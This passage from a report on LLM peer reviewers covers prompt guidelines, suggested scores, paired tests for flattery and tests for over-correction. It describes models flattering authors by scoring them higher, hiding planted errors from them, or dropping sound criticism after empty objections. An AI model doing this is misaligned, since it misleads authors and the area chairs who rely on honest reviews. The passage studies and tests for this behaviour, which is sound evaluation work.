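| Qwen3-32B | 3.58 | 2.51 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

The official NeurIPS guidelines reduced the error by about 30% in all three models. Rewording them removed most of that benefit, even though the criteria were meant to stay the same, so a conference can't assume that sensible guidelines will work however they are worded. For one model, the error was slightly higher with either the reworded NeurIPS guidelines or the official ARR guidelines than with no guidelines.

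A stricter scoring procedure didn't help either. When the models had to add or subtract a point for each checklist item, their errors rose to around 4 or more.

The researchers also plotted the scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Without guidelines the scores bunched together, and with the NeurIPS guidelines they spread out and followed the human scores more closely. The paper describes the bunching as a safe guess at the average human score, but the error seems too large for that. If the human scores varied about as much as in OpenReviewer's test, guessing their average every time would give an error of only about 1.2, lower than even the best result, 2.07. The model's scores were probably bunched well away from the human average, most likely above it, in which case the guidelines made the model less lenient as well as spreading out its scores.

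### Suggesting a score

Another option is to tell the model roughly what score a paper deserves. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) tested this with Llama and Falcon models on 98 health research papers, which specialists had scored from 1 to 4 for a British university's internal assessment. When the prompt included the specialists' rounded average score, the models' scores matched it more often in all seven set-ups. The largest model's match rate rose from 64% to 84%.

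The models didn't simply copy the suggestion. When the researchers suggested each score from 1 to 4 for every paper, the model's score matched the suggested one 32% of the time. A model that ignored the suggestions and always gave a paper the same score would match 25% of the time.

The suggestion could also change the written review. Reviews usually became more positive when it corrected a score that had been too low, and usually said less about the paper's novelty when it corrected one that had been too high. But reviews whose inflated scores had been corrected still left out most of the specialists' criticisms. Their coverage of those criticisms was 0.24, where 1 means full coverage, barely above the 0.20 for reviews whose scores stayed too high. Among papers that the models had first underrated, coverage of the specialists' praise was at least 0.76.

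A suggested score can therefore make the verdict less lenient without helping the model find the flaws that justify a harsher one. Someone must also already know the right score. A wrong suggestion, such as an author's remark that the paper deserves an 8, could skew both the score and the review's text. A conference that wants an independent opinion should probably keep other people's scores out of the prompt.

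### Paired tests for flattery

To find out whether a remedy has worked, a developer can change one thing at a time and repeat each review several times. Three tests would cover the main cases:

1. Change the reader. The model reviews the same paper for someone who claims to have written it and for an area chair. If the author consistently gets a higher score or hears about fewer serious problems, that is flattery. Gentler wording alone isn't.
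2. Plant an error in the paper and again change the reader. A model that reports the error to the area chair but not to the author is flattering the author. If it tells neither of them, it probably missed the error.
3. Object to the review. The tester answers sound criticisms with empty objections and mistaken ones with evidence, and sometimes just asks the model to reconsider. Dropping sound criticism more often after an empty objection than after a neutral request suggests flattery. To check whether the model would defer to anyone, the tester can attribute the same objection to another reviewer.

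Suppose that in the second test the model reports 70 of 100 planted errors to area chairs and 50 to authors, including 45 that it reports to both. That leaves 25 errors reported only to area chairs and 5 reported only to authors. If the reader made no difference, these 30 errors would tend to split evenly. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 3,000 tests, so it would be strong evidence of flattery.

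Mohsin and colleagues' feedback test resembles the first of these, but its texts are much shorter than a research paper. In a long review, a model has more chances to leave out a serious problem while still sounding critical.

### Over-correction

A model that finds fault with everything would pass the first two tests, because it would be equally harsh to authors and area chairs and would report many of the planted errors. The developer therefore also needs to test the model on sound papers, and can use the original versions of the papers from the planted-error test.

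Suppose two models each review 100 papers and a flawed version of each. The first model reports a fatal flaw in 90 of the flawed versions and 80 of the originals. The second reports one in 70 of the flawed versions and 10 of the originals. The first model looks better on the flawed versions alone, but only 53% of its reports are about flawed versions, compared with 88% for the second. Experts should check some of the reports about the originals, because published papers can contain real errors that nobody has noticed.

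A harsh model can also miss real strengths without inventing any faults. Some of the newest models already rate award-winning papers too low. A developer could ask specialists to list the main strengths of some excellent papers, then check whether the model recognises those strengths before and after the remedy. The scores of these papers matter as much as those of weak ones, because if both fall by the same amount, the model has become stricter but no better at distinguishing excellent papers from weak ones.
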